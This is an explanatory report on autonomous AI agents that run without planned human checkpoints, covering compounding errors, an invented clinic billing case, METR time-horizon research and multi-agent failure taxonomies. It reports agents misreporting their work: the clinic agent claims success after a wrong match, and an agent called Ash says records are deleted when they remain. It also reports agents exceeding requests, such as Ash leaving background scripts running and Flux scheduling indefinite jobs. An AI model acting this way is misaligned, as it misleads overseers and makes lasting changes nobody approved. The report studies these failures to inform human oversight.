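# Autonomous AI agents without planned human checkpoints: compounding errors, unnoticed privacy violations and unclear accountability

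## What is an autonomous agent, and what is a human checkpoint?

An AI agent is a software system, usually built around a large language model, that pursues a goal by choosing and carrying out a series of actions with tools such as a browser, a database or an email account. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers and process paperwork. An autonomous agent carries out many such actions with little or no human involvement. This saves labour, because a person who has to approve every action still does much of the work. However, the agent can also build on its own mistakes, send personal information to the wrong recipient and finish the job before anyone has looked at it. Many organisations therefore add human checkpoints, which are points fixed in advance at which a named person must review the work before, or shortly after, it goes further.

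The word "agent" has no settled definition. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) acknowledges this in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a guide for organisations that deploy agents. The framework identifies some common features: agents plan, decide and act with a degree of independence, over multiple steps, towards a goal that a user has set.

### The agent loop

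A chatbot that only answers questions stops after it replies. A wrong reply usually does damage only if a person believes it or acts on it. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with an agent working in a financial account or a hospital, where the same error can become an action that is hard to reverse.

An agent runs the model inside a loop. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic cycle as perceive, retrieve, plan, act and observe. The surrounding software gives the model the current state of the task and any relevant material from memory. The model selects an action, such as a database search. The software executes it with a tool and adds the result to the model's input, and the cycle begins again. The loop ends when the agent reaches the goal or meets a stopping condition.

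The model's output in one cycle therefore affects its input in the next. If an early search returns the wrong record, that record stays in the input, and later actions will rely on it unless something prompts the model to check the database again.

Engineers call the software around the model a harness. It supplies the tools and permissions and limits the loop, for example by capping its steps, time or cost. These limits stop an agent from running forever, but they do not involve a person. To involve one, the harness has to hold an action back until someone responds. Instructing the model to ask first is a weaker safeguard. IMDA's advice on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant agent, recommends enforcing human approval through system-level controls where possible, because an agent may bypass or "forget" an instruction in its prompt.

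Researchers disagree about how little human involvement makes an agent autonomous. *A Call for Collaborative Intelligence* (Zou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) defines an autonomous agent as one that completes its tasks without human intervention. Syed and colleagues use a looser definition, in which people still oversee the system but far less often than it acts. The looser definition is more useful here because it draws attention to the periods between human reviews.

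*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) uses a different scale, which ranks systems by how much of the program the model controls. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At successively higher levels, the model chooses between branches of the program, chooses tools and their inputs, and decides whether the program runs another step. The paper calls a system "fully autonomous" only if it can write and execute its own code beyond predefined constraints. An agent with a short, fixed list of tools falls below that level, but it may still run from start to finish without anyone checking it.

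IMDA avoids this confusion by separating an agent's action-space (what its tools and permissions allow it to do) from its autonomy (how far it can decide for itself how to reach the goal). Autonomy depends partly on human involvement, for which IMDA describes four levels:

- a person reviews and approves every action;
- the agent and a person work together, with approval at significant steps;
- the agent needs approval only at critical steps or after failures;
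- the agent needs no approval, though someone may audit its actions afterwards.

An agent without planned checkpoints operates at the last of these levels, with no guarantee that the audit will happen.

### An invented example: the clinic's billing agent

The following case is invented. A clinic sets an agent to work on its unpaid invoices and gives it access to patient records, the billing system and email. A software vendor built the agent, using a language model from another company, the model developer. The agent completes the task in 40 steps, and nobody at the clinic has arranged to review any of them. Four of the steps matter:

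- **Step 6:** the agent matches an invoice to the wrong patient, who has the same name as the right one.
- **Step 15:** it sends that patient's diagnosis to an insurer.
- **Step 30:** it files a correction based on the mistaken match.
- **Step 40:** it reports success.

The clinic is the deployer, the organisation that puts the agent to work and gives it access. The vendor, which built the agent, and the model developer are both developers. Real arrangements can involve more parties, and IMDA also includes platform and tool providers in the supply chain. One organisation may hold several roles. For example, a clinic that built its own agent would be both developer and deployer.

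### Steps, trajectories and irreversible actions

A step is one action by the agent and the result it gets back. At step 6 in the clinic, the agent searches the patient records, receives a result and links a patient to the invoice. A trajectory is the full sequence of steps in one task, in this case all 40.

*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing agents by Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, distinguishes between the "trajectory" and the outcome of an attempt. The trajectory is the complete record of the attempt, including tool calls, intermediate results and the agent's closing message. The outcome is the final state of the environment. An agent that books travel may end by saying it has booked a flight, but the outcome depends on whether the reservation exists in the database. Similarly, the clinic's agent ends by reporting success. That report is part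 of the trajectory, while the outcome includes a false correction and an insurer holding a diagnosis it should never have received.

An irreversible action is one whose effects nobody can undo. IMDA's examples are permanently deleting data, sending communications and making payments. Whether an action is reversible also depends on what happens outside the software. An agent can easily reschedule a meeting, but it cannot take back an email that an outside recipient has read, and a database change may be hard to reverse if it has already triggered a contract or a sale.

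Some of the clinic's steps are easier to reverse than others. At step 6 the mistake exists only inside the clinic's systems, and a clerk who noticed it could fix it in moments. Step 15 is irreversible. The clinic can ask the insurer to delete the diagnosis, but it cannot ensure that no one there has read or copied it. The correction at step 30 is probably reversible, provided someone discovers it is wrong.

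### Three forms of checkpoint

Zhou and colleagues identify three common ways to place human review in the agent loop: approval before an action, review after it, and escalation when a risk signal appears.

An **approval gate** is a checkpoint where the harness pauses before an action and proceeds only if a person explicitly confirms it. In the clinic, a gate before step 15 would show a billing clerk the invoice, the patient record and the intended recipient, and the diagnosis would not be sent unless the clerk approved.

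The European Union's AI Act requires a strict human checkpoint for remote biometric identification, which means identifying people at a distance from features such as their faces. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, a deployer may not act on such an identification until at least two competent people have separately verified it. The rule has exceptions, including for some uses in law enforcement and border control.

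When a person approves one action, that approval can also cover later actions that no person has seen. CodeBuddy, a coding agent from the Chinese technology company Tencent, asks before it edits files, but IMDA reports that the approval lasts for the whole session. Permission for a shell command, a direct instruction to the computer's operating system, can be permanent for that command or project. CodeBuddy can ask again if a later command looks suspicious.

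**Review after an action.** The agent acts, and a person inspects the result either before the agent commits it or continues, or at a set time soon afterwards. Dayos, a business software company, uses the delayed kind for simple IT requests such as password resets. Its agent handles these without an engineer, and a designated reviewer audits a cross-section of them biweekly. This is reasonable for mistakes that someone can reverse. It would do little for the clinic at step 15, because the review would come after the diagnosis had been sent, and the sample might not include that message.

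**Escalation on a risk signal.** The agent runs alone until a stated condition applies, then halts and asks for human input. Zhou and colleagues mention sensitive data, irreversible operations and confidence below a threshold as possible signals. IMDA adds unusual behaviour, such as an agent entering a database outside the scope of its work. The clinic could have made the agent halt whenever two patients shared a name. Such a rule works only if someone has anticipated the condition and the software can detect it. A low-confidence trigger would not have helped if the agent had assigned high confidence to the wrong match.

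A deployer can combine these forms, for example with a gate on outgoing medical data and a weekly review of internal billing changes. Even careful instructions at the start of a task do not count as a checkpoint, because there is no work to review yet.

### How a checkpoint differs from a log and a stop button

A log records what an agent does but does not stop it. It may contain every model call, tool call and change to memory, which helps people find faults and investigate incidents. IMDA classes human approvals as controls and treats logging and monitoring as a separate component of an agent. The AI Act also separates logging from human oversight. *Article 12* requires high-risk AI systems to allow the automatic recording of events, while Article 14 contains the rules on human oversight.

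In the clinic, a complete log would show the search at step 6 and the record the agent selected, but the agent would still have sent the diagnosis nine steps later. A log can supply the material for a checkpoint if a named person has to read it at a fixed time, but if staff open it only after a complaint, it is evidence for an investigation. Even then, it may leave out how people were involved. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that the usual entries, such as inputs, outputs and tool calls, are insufficient for high-risk work that people and AI do together, where failures often come from unclear roles, delegation or the way people exercise oversight.

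An alert to a supervisor is a form of monitoring if the agent carries on, and an escalation checkpoint if the agent halts until the supervisor answers.

Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system can, as appropriate and proportionate, halt it in a safe state through a stop button or a similar procedure. A stop button is valuable in an emergency, but the agent continues unless someone presses it, whereas an approval gate blocks the action until someone approves it. A clerk at the clinic would have had to be watching between steps 6 and 15, recognise the mistaken match and press the button in time. Pressing it at step 20 would have prevented the false correction but not the disclosure.

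An approval gate also needs to keep the action blocked until a human responds. If a system treats an unanswered request as approval after ten minutes, the action goes ahead unless someone stops it in time. IMDA recommends denying the action by default when the approval process fails, for example because the human supervisor is unreachable.

### What makes a checkpoint structured

People often intervene in an agent's work in unplanned ways. A clerk may glance at the screen, or a patient may call about a strange letter. These interventions can catch serious errors, but the deployer cannot rely on them. A structured checkpoint has four elements that the deployer decides in advance.

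A planned human checkpoint needs a set place in the task. For example, a clinic might require review before any message containing patient data leaves its systems. The checkpoint also needs a named reviewer, because if requests go to a shared inbox, each member of staff may assume that someone else will deal with them.

The reviewer then needs a specific question, such as "Do the date of birth and patient number on this record match the invoice?", which directs them to the fact that was wrong at step 6. A prompt like "Continue?" makes it easy to say yes and doesn't indicate what to examine. IMDA advises deployers to keep requests short and make the risk clear, rather than present long logs or raw data. It also notes that a choice between approving and rejecting is sometimes too narrow, and that a reviewer may do better to edit the agent's plan before it proceeds.

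Finally, the checkpoint produces a record of who reviewed the action, what information they had and what they decided. For high-risk actions, IMDA suggests that deployers can also require a written justification. These records establish that a particular person had the opportunity and the duty to review the action, but that person may still miss an error, since people can approve requests out of habit or fatigue.

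### Three connected failures

The clinic had no such arrangement, and its agent's 40 steps contain three failures. The agent compounded an error by treating the mistaken match at step 6 as a fact and reusing it at steps 15 and 30. It violated a patient's privacy without anyone noticing, by giving an insurer a diagnosis that had nothing to do with the invoice. It also left accountability unclear, meaning that no identifiable person or organisation clearly had the duty to explain the agent's actions and bear their consequences. Each failure makes the others worse. The wrong match caused the disclosure, and because the agent reported success at step 40, the clinic had no reason to look for either. Nobody had approved the message to the insurer, so the patient had no reviewer to ask for an explanation, and the clinic, the vendor and the model developer could each point to a decision that another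 had made. Until one of them takes responsibility for tracing the fault, the agent may match the same two patients wrongly again.

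## How quickly do errors add up over a long series of actions?

The clinic's billing agent took 40 steps, and one wrong match at step 6 spoiled the job. A longer task gives an agent more chances to make such a mistake. The effect of length depends on how often a step goes wrong and whether the agent can recover.

### The basic formula

Suppose an agent has the same probability p of completing each step of a task correctly, and a single error ruins the result. The probability of getting two steps in a row right is p × p, and the probability of getting all n steps right is p^n.

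An agent that gets 99% of its steps right would complete a 100-step task only about 37% of the time, because 0.99^100 is about 0.37. At 99.9% per step, it would succeed about 90% of the time. If p is the probability of getting each step right, the chance of completing n steps is p^n, which falls to one half when n = ln(0.5)/ln(p).

| Success per step | Success over 40 steps | Success over 100 steps | Length at which success falls to one half |
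|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 13% | 0.6% | 14 steps |
| 99% | 67% | 37% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 96% | 90% | 693 steps |
| 99.99% | 99.6% | 99% | 6,931 steps |

Raising an agent's accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% cuts its error rate from one step in 100 to one in 1,000, so it can work about ten times as long before its chance of success drops to one half. A test of single steps would barely show the improvement.

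In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use this relationship to argue that short tests can make AI progress look slower than it is. For the feasible task length to double from 1 step to 2, then 4, 8 and 16, accuracy per step has to rise from 50% to about 71%, 84%, 92% and 96%. Each doubling takes a smaller gain in accuracy than the one before.

A 50% chance of success is far too low for most unattended work. If the clinic wanted 99% of its 40-step tasks to finish without error, the agent could make only about one wrong step in 4,000.

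These figures depend on the error rate staying constant and the agent never correcting a mistake. Sinha and colleagues make both assumptions for the calculation, then test how models behave in practice.

### Does the error rate stay constant?

A model can fail a long task because it plans badly or because it makes mistakes while carrying out a good plan. Sinha and colleagues designed a task that tests only how well a model carries out a plan, which they call execution. The model receives a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn it gets one word, looks up the number and adds it to a running total. The task supplies both the plan (the words) and the knowledge (the dictionary), so the model only has to execute.

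The researchers tested seven models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families and told them to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first step. But the best model, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% per turn would take 69 turns to fall to a 50% chance.

Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on. The researchers counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong, so a wrong total carrying over into later answers does not by itself explain the fall.

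Sinha and colleagues considered two explanations for the drop in accuracy. Models may become less accurate as the input gets longer, whatever it contains, or they may make more errors when the input contains their own earlier errors. To separate the two, they replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, varied the share that were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy was lower than at the start even when all the earlier answers were correct, so the length of the input had an effect. It fell further as the share of wrong answers rose, an effect they call self-conditioning. They suggest that this happens because models learn to produce the likeliest continuation of a text, and a text full of errors is likely to continue with another.

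Self-conditioning makes further errors more likely once the first has happened. It cannot make the first error come sooner, because the model has no earlier error in its context. The basic formula does not capture this effect, since it counts a task with one error and a task with ten as the same failure. A clinic's agent that misdirects one letter would therefore be counted the same as one that misdirects ten.

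Larger models executed more turns before failing. Those with over 200 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history contained no errors. But they still got worse as the researchers added errors to the history, so size alone did not remove self-conditioning.

Reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, did much better. The Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on were equally accurate at turn 100 whether their earlier answers were right or wrong. Their training may have taught them to produce a correct result instead of a likely continuation. Or they may start each turn afresh, because the software removes their earlier reasoning from the input.

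Asking models to check their own totals worked less well. Gemma3 models improved at first but ran out of input space sooner, while the Qwen3 reasoning models sometimes made arithmetic mistakes during the check.

Reasoning also let models execute far more steps in a single turn. Sinha and colleagues measured the longest list of words that each model could add up with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. Without reasoning, even very large models managed no more than six. If the basic formula holds, GPT-5 made roughly one error per 10,000 steps.

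Adding numbers is much simpler than handling a clinic's invoices, and success at it does not guarantee success at real work. The researchers also read failed agent runs from three more realistic standard tests. They judged that something similar to self-conditioning occurred in about 20% of failures on GAIA, which sets questions for general assistants, 33% on WebShop, a simulated online shop, and 48% on ALFWorld, a simulated household. These are rough estimates, because people can often disagree about whether a step in such a task was wrong. The finding that reasoning removes self-conditioning comes from the addition task, so it may not carry over to agents that use real tools.

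### METR's time horizons and the half-life model

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, has collected a larger body of evidence from software tasks. It gives agents tasks that skilled professionals have also attempted and measures difficulty by how long the professionals took. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), by Thomas Kwa and colleagues, introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that an agent can complete with a 50% success rate. An agent with a two-hour horizon does not necessarily work for two hours, because agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

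In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2025) found that a very simple model fitted these results about as well as METR's own. The model assumes that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute a human would need to do the task. This is the basic formula with minutes in place of steps, and it gives each agent a half-life, like a radioactive substance. An agent that succeeds on 50% of one-hour tasks should succeed on 25% of two-hour tasks and 12.5% of three-hour tasks.

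The model also predicts that an agent's 80% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time, is ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or 0.32, times its 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best AI model in the data Ord used, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. The ratio is 0.25, which Ord considered close enough to the prediction given how noisy the results were.

Claude Opus 4.5, a later model, is much further from the prediction. On METR's older set of tasks, its 50% horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes, but its 80% horizon was only 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon is 0.09. With a constant failure rate, the 80% horizon would have been about 93 minutes.

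One plausible explanation is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. If an agent had a half-life of 20 hours on easy tasks and one hour on hard tasks, and a test had equal numbers of each, the agent's overall 50% horizon would be about 3 hours 14 minutes and its 80% horizon about 41 minutes. The ratio is 0.21, well below 0.32, even though the failure rate is constant within each task. Hard tasks cause most of the failures at short lengths, which lowers the 80% horizon, while success on long but easy tasks raises the 50% horizon.

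In METR's tests, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. An agent with an average success rate of 50% can therefore be almost certain to fail on a large group of tasks.

The ratio for Opus 4.5 is also weaker evidence than it looks, because METR reads both horizons from a single S-shaped curve fitted to all of the model's results. The ratio therefore reflects only how steep the curve is, and a few surprising failures on short tasks or successes on long ones could change it.

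Ord dropped the assumption of a constant failure rate in February 2026. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he cites an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who fitted a curve that allows the failure rate to rise or fall during a task. The rate fell for every model. Ord concluded that the further agents get into a task, the less likely they are to fail in the next minute.

However, *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve. The curve alone therefore doesn't show whether an agent becomes more reliable during a task or fails at a constant rate on tasks of varying difficulty. A ratio of one quarter or less between the two horizons, as with Opus 4.5, is compatible with a constant failure rate within each task.

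Running the same task more than once provides some of the missing information. Suppose an agent succeeds on half of all tasks of a certain length. If it always solves some tasks and never solves others, two attempts at the same task will both succeed half the time. If every attempt is a coin toss, both will succeed only a quarter of the time. Zhao used repeated runs from METR's data and found no evidence that the failure rate falls during a task. For five leading models in the older data, the results suggest that it rises.

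That last finding is tentative. It disappears in METR's newer data if Zhao includes only tasks that METR timed people doing, and it depends on several assumptions that the data cannot confirm. It could also mean that difficulty for an agent grows faster than the time a person needs. Researchers would have to test agents on shorter and longer versions of the same task to settle the question.

The choice of curve matters most for organisations that need very reliable agents. If Opus 4.5 had a constant failure rate and a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, it would succeed 99% of the time on tasks of about 4 minutes. If its success rate instead followed METR's type of curve that far from the 50% point, it would reach 99% only on tasks of about 7 seconds. Both figures are extrapolations, and METR does not publish 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very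 short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. Ord also calls 99% horizons deeply uncertain.

### Where agents break down

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, made tasks longer to find out where agents begin to fail. They either added steps that an agent could not skip or joined several tasks into one. The tasks involved websites, computer operating systems, databases and simulated robots. The researchers collected more than 3,100 trajectories from agents built on versions of GPT-5 and Claude 4.

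In all four areas, success held up fairly well on the shorter versions and then dropped sharply. If the chance of failure per subtask were constant, the largest drop would instead come at the beginning. For example, an agent that succeeds on 80% of single subtasks would succeed on 64% of pairs, 51% of groups of three and 41% of groups of four.

Wang and colleagues counted subtasks, and an added subtask can require several actions and extra coordination, so the sharp drop does not prove that agents make more errors per action as they go on. It does suggest that good results on short tasks are a poor guide to results on longer ones. The number of added subtasks that agents could handle also varied by type of work. Agents on websites failed after very few additions, and those controlling simulated robots got much worse with even a small extension, whereas agents working with operating systems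 and databases coped with more. A deployer therefore cannot assume that a task length that is safe for one kind of work is safe for another.

The researchers then used a language model to classify the failures. It agreed closely with a human expert on a sample of 40 trajectories, although two human experts agreed less closely with each other. Planning mistakes were a major cause of failure, particularly when agents divided a task poorly. Agents also lost information that no longer fitted into their input.

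Sometimes an agent overlooked an instruction that was still available to it. In one example, a user told an agent never to touch a database's payment tables. During a later clean-up, the agent proposed deleting an index, a structure that speeds up searches, from those tables. If the clinic had told its agent at the start never to send diagnoses to insurers, the agent could likewise have overlooked that rule by step 15.

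GPT-5 and Claude 4 are no longer among the strongest models, so the breaking points have probably moved. Wang and colleagues argue that better models alone will not solve the problem, but they did not test newer models.

### The latest horizons and their limits

Kwa and colleagues found that METR's time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR (2026), announcing a larger set of tasks called *Time Horizon 1.1*, put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days.

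The newest models have become difficult to measure because they can solve many of METR's hardest tasks. METR estimated a 50% horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, but the plausible range ran from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

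In November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues), an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relies on a report by The Information. The length of task that leading models can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months.

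Models did less well on work that required judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff considered none of the results useful.

Figures from inside AI companies are also more modest. OpenAI estimates that by October 2026 its agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help, and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. Both figures had at least doubled since March. If the failure rate were constant, doubling the length of a task would square the success rate, so 46% would fall to about 21%. The smaller drop to 35% could again reflect a mixture of easy and hard tasks, although researchers may also choose different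 kinds of work for longer tasks.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, a November 2026 essay by the writer Ramez Naam, estimates from company data that agents reach an 80% success rate only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on METR's tests are more than 30 times longer. The comparison is approximate because Naam adjusted the OpenAI figure upwards to allow for unclear instructions and faulty tools, but the adjustment is too small to explain the gap.

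Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's own list of how its tests differ from ordinary work, which includes automatic scoring, no interaction with other agents and very few "punishing" tasks. An agent in such a test can often make a mistake, notice it and try again without lasting harm, but an agent that mistakenly sends a diagnosis to an insurer cannot take it back.

An agent may also make a serious mistake in a task it finishes. ShellBench, a benchmark of everyday personal tasks involving emails, calendars and receipts, checks for safety failures as well as correct results. About 10% of the attempts that generally produced the right result still broke at least one safety requirement, according to UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts*. GPT-6 Astra scored highest but succeeded in all three identical runs on fewer than half of the tasks. One success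 is therefore weak evidence that an agent will do the same job correctly next time.

### Can agents repair their own mistakes?

The basic formula underestimates the chance of success for an agent that notices and corrects its errors. If an agent gets 1% of its steps wrong but repairs nine out of ten of those errors before they matter, only one step in 1,000 does lasting damage. The task length at which the chance of success falls to one half then rises from 69 steps to 693. Human review can help in the same way if the reviewer catches the error in time.

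There is good evidence that agents have become better at recovering from errors. Kwa and colleagues attribute the growth in time horizons mainly to agents being more reliable and better at adapting to mistakes, along with improved reasoning and tool use. A programming agent can run its code, read the error message and try another approach. Many of METR's longer tasks depend on such repeated debugging, so an agent that couldn't recover from errors would rarely finish them.

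Ord noted that human success in METR's data fell more slowly on long tasks than a constant failure rate would predict. This may be because people are better than AI agents at correcting earlier mistakes, but it could also be a result of combining data from people with different levels of skill.

To repair an error, an agent must notice it while it can still fix it. This is easier in software tasks, because faulty code often fails visibly and the agent can usually change it. But the clinic's agent received no error message at step 6. The patient record was genuine, the name matched and the search had worked as intended, so the agent had no obvious reason to check the match before it sent the diagnosis at step 15.

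## How does one wrong step spread, and why does the agent report success?

At step 6, the clinic's agent matched Patient A's invoice to Patient B, who has the same name. An error like this can spread through the agent's context, its plan, its saved notes, the outside systems it changes and the other agents that read its output.

### Inside the agent's own work

After step 6, the agent's context (the text the model receives in each cycle) contains a statement that the invoice belongs to Patient B. Nothing marks this as a guess based on a name, so it looks the same as a checked match. At step 15, the agent needs a diagnosis for the insurer, finds Patient B's name in its context and correctly looks up Patient B's diagnosis. Earlier errors can also make a model more likely to make new ones, through the self-conditioning described above, but the wrong match does harm even if every later step is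 correct.

An early mistake, such as retrieving the wrong data, makes everything after it wrong. *Aegis* (2025), a study of 142 failed agent runs, calls this a cascading failure and so counts only the first failed part of each task.

False beliefs of this kind are a common cause of failure. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) studied agents that work by typing commands into a computer. They combined seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, with three harnesses and collected 1,794 usable runs on 89 tasks. Of these runs, 1,184 failed. To identify the error that determined each failure, a language model drafted notes on the run, and two people then read the whole run and settled the labels. In 31% of failed runs, that error was a false premise, meaning the agent acted on an assumption it had not verified. A lack of knowledge about the subject or the tools came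 second, at 24%.

In one of these runs, the agent had to create a shared folder in a particular place. It tried to use sudo, a program that runs commands with an administrator's rights, but got an error because sudo was not installed. The agent concluded that it lacked permission to create the folder there and created it somewhere else. It then checked the folder's access settings, which were all correct, but the folder was in the wrong place.

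A false belief also shapes the agent's plan. The clinic's agent might plan to send Patient B's diagnosis to the insurer, wait for a reply and settle the balance. Each action is sensible if the match is right. Even a warning may then lead to another error. If the insurer replies that Patient B had no treatment on the date of the invoice, the agent could question the match, or it could decide that the date is wrong and file a correction, as it does at step 30.

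Zhao and colleagues saw the second kind of response in 24% of failed runs: the agent noticed that something was wrong but spent most of its remaining steps repairing the wrong problem. These runs continued for a median of 21 steps after they could no longer succeed.

Saved notes can carry the error into later tasks. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes how the OpenClaw assistant keeps long-term notes and daily logs in files that the agent can search and edit. If the clinic's agent records in one of these files that the account belongs to Patient B, it can start next month's run with the wrong match but without the search that produced it.

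Correcting one copy of an error may leave others in place. Shapira and colleagues let twenty researchers test a group of OpenClaw agents for two weeks. One agent, Ash, removed several people's names from its memory files and reported that the record was gone, but the names were still in the conversation it was working from. A clinic that corrects its agent's notes would also have to start a new session, or the old match could return.

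### Changes to outside systems

Once the insurer has stored the diagnosis and the clinic's billing system has accepted the correction, restarting the agent with an empty context and clean notes would not remove the error. The next agent to search for Patient B would find a billing record that appears to confirm the match, although that record exists only because of the first agent's mistake. A clerk could easily take the record as confirmation too.

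Some changes also keep having effects after the agent has finished. In one test by Shapira and colleagues, a researcher asked Ash to write the time of its last check into a file and to watch whether the file became out of date. Ash started two scripts that ran unattended in the background, with no condition for stopping, and announced "Setup Complete!" When the researcher asked what would happen with ten files instead of one, Ash correctly listed problems such as wasted resources, but it left the existing scripts running.

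In another test, a researcher told Ash and a second agent, Flux, to reply to each other's messages. The exchange lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write. Flux also set up a scheduled job to check for new messages indefinitely.

These tests show how an agent can turn a short request into a permanent change on someone's server. Anyone who read only "Setup Complete!" would not have known that the scripts would run indefinitely. The researchers were trying to provoke endless loops, so the tests do not show how often loops occur in ordinary use.

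### When a second agent relies on the first

Suppose the clinic has another agent that collects debts. It receives a message that Patient B owes money and writes to Patient B. This agent has never seen the search at step 6, so it is even less likely to notice the mistake. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) describes the general problem, in which one agent's output becomes another's input and an unchecked error can travel down the whole chain.

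*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports a case in which agents estimated probabilities one after another, and the later agents answered confidently without checking whether the earlier ones had found any substantial evidence. When agents instead criticised each other's estimates, pressure to agree suppressed a correct minority view. Adding agents can therefore remove justified doubts as well as raise them.

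The best-known classification of such failures is MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy. Cemri and Pan (2025) and their co-authors introduced it in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* They first studied 150 traces, or records of runs, closely with expert annotators, who agreed well with one another. They then used a language model to label a larger set of 1,642 traces from seven popular systems. The taxonomy has 14 types of failure in three groups:

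- **System design** accounted for about 44% of failures. It includes unclear tasks and roles.
- **Misalignment between agents** accounted for about 32%, for example when one agent ignored what another had told it.
- **Verification** accounted for about 24%. It includes missing, incomplete and incorrect checks of the result.

Many of these systems had an agent to check the work, but its checks were often superficial. It might confirm that a program compiled without testing whether the program did what the user wanted. A similar agent at the clinic could approve the message to the insurer just because it had a name, a diagnosis and a valid address.

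The original MAST study covered systems whose agents shared a coordinator and a workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) extends MAST to agents that act for separate parties and hold private information, as the clinic's agent would if it dealt with an agent at the insurer. Some of the original failures, such as losing a shared conversation history, do not arise in this setting. Others become more severe, and some new ones appear only because the agents serve different parties. For instance, an insurer's agent checking the diagnosis could not simply open the clinic's patient records.

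### Does a central coordinator contain errors?

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports that independent agents amplify errors by a factor of 17.2, while a central coordinator limits this to a factor of 4.4.

The researchers compared a single agent with four kinds of team. They tested 260 combinations of model, team design and benchmark, and kept the tools, instructions and computing budget the same. In independent teams, agents worked alone and the software joined their answers without comparing them. In centralised teams, a coordinating agent divided up the work and checked the results. In decentralised teams, the agents debated with each other, and hybrid teams combined a coordinator with some direct messages between agents.

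The amplification factor does not measure how many more wrong answers a team gives. Kim and colleagues define it as the extra computing work that arises from failures of coordination, which they estimate from the text in the agents' traces. A single agent has a factor of 1. The share of tasks that each design failed gives a very different picture:

| Design | Amplification factor | Tasks failed | Failures relative to a single agent |
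|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 1.0 | 53% | 1.00 |
| Independent | 17.2 | 63% | 1.18 |
| Decentralised | 7.8 | 52% | 0.98 |
| Centralised | 4.4 | 54% | 1.01 |
| Hybrid | 5.1 | 55% | 1.03 |

The last column divides each design's average failure rate by the single agent's. The single agent failed 53% of tasks, so no team could have failed twice as often. Kim and colleagues report a ratio of about 1.1 to 1.3, which is somewhat higher than their averages imply for most designs.

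The factor is also hard to read as a measure of extra work. Independent agents exchange no messages, and the paper records no coordination failures for them, yet they have by far the highest factor. The factor did not help predict success once the researchers accounted for other features of the teams, such as efficiency.

*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) gives an upper limit on the chance of failure. Suppose n agents work on separate parts of a task, each has probability p of making an error, and one error spoils the result. The chance of failure is then 1 − (1 − p)^n, which is at most n times p. Three agents that each make an error 1% of the time would fail almost 3% of the time. If a coordinator caught three-quarters of their errors, the rate would fall to about 0.75%.

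This calculation assumes that the agents make errors independently and that the coordinator catches a steady share of them. If all three agents and the coordinator relied on the same mistaken patient match, their outputs could all be wrong and still agree.

Some evidence suggests that cross-checking helps. In the experiments by Kim and colleagues, teams whose members or coordinator checked the work made 22.7% fewer factual errors on average than a single agent. Overall performance depended heavily on the task. Centralised teams did 81% better than a single agent on financial analysis, which divides easily into separate parts, but 50% worse on a planning game in which each move depended on the last.

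### Why nobody notices the error

A silent error produces no failure message or other visible sign when it happens. The wrong match at step 6 was silent because the search had worked and returned a real record.

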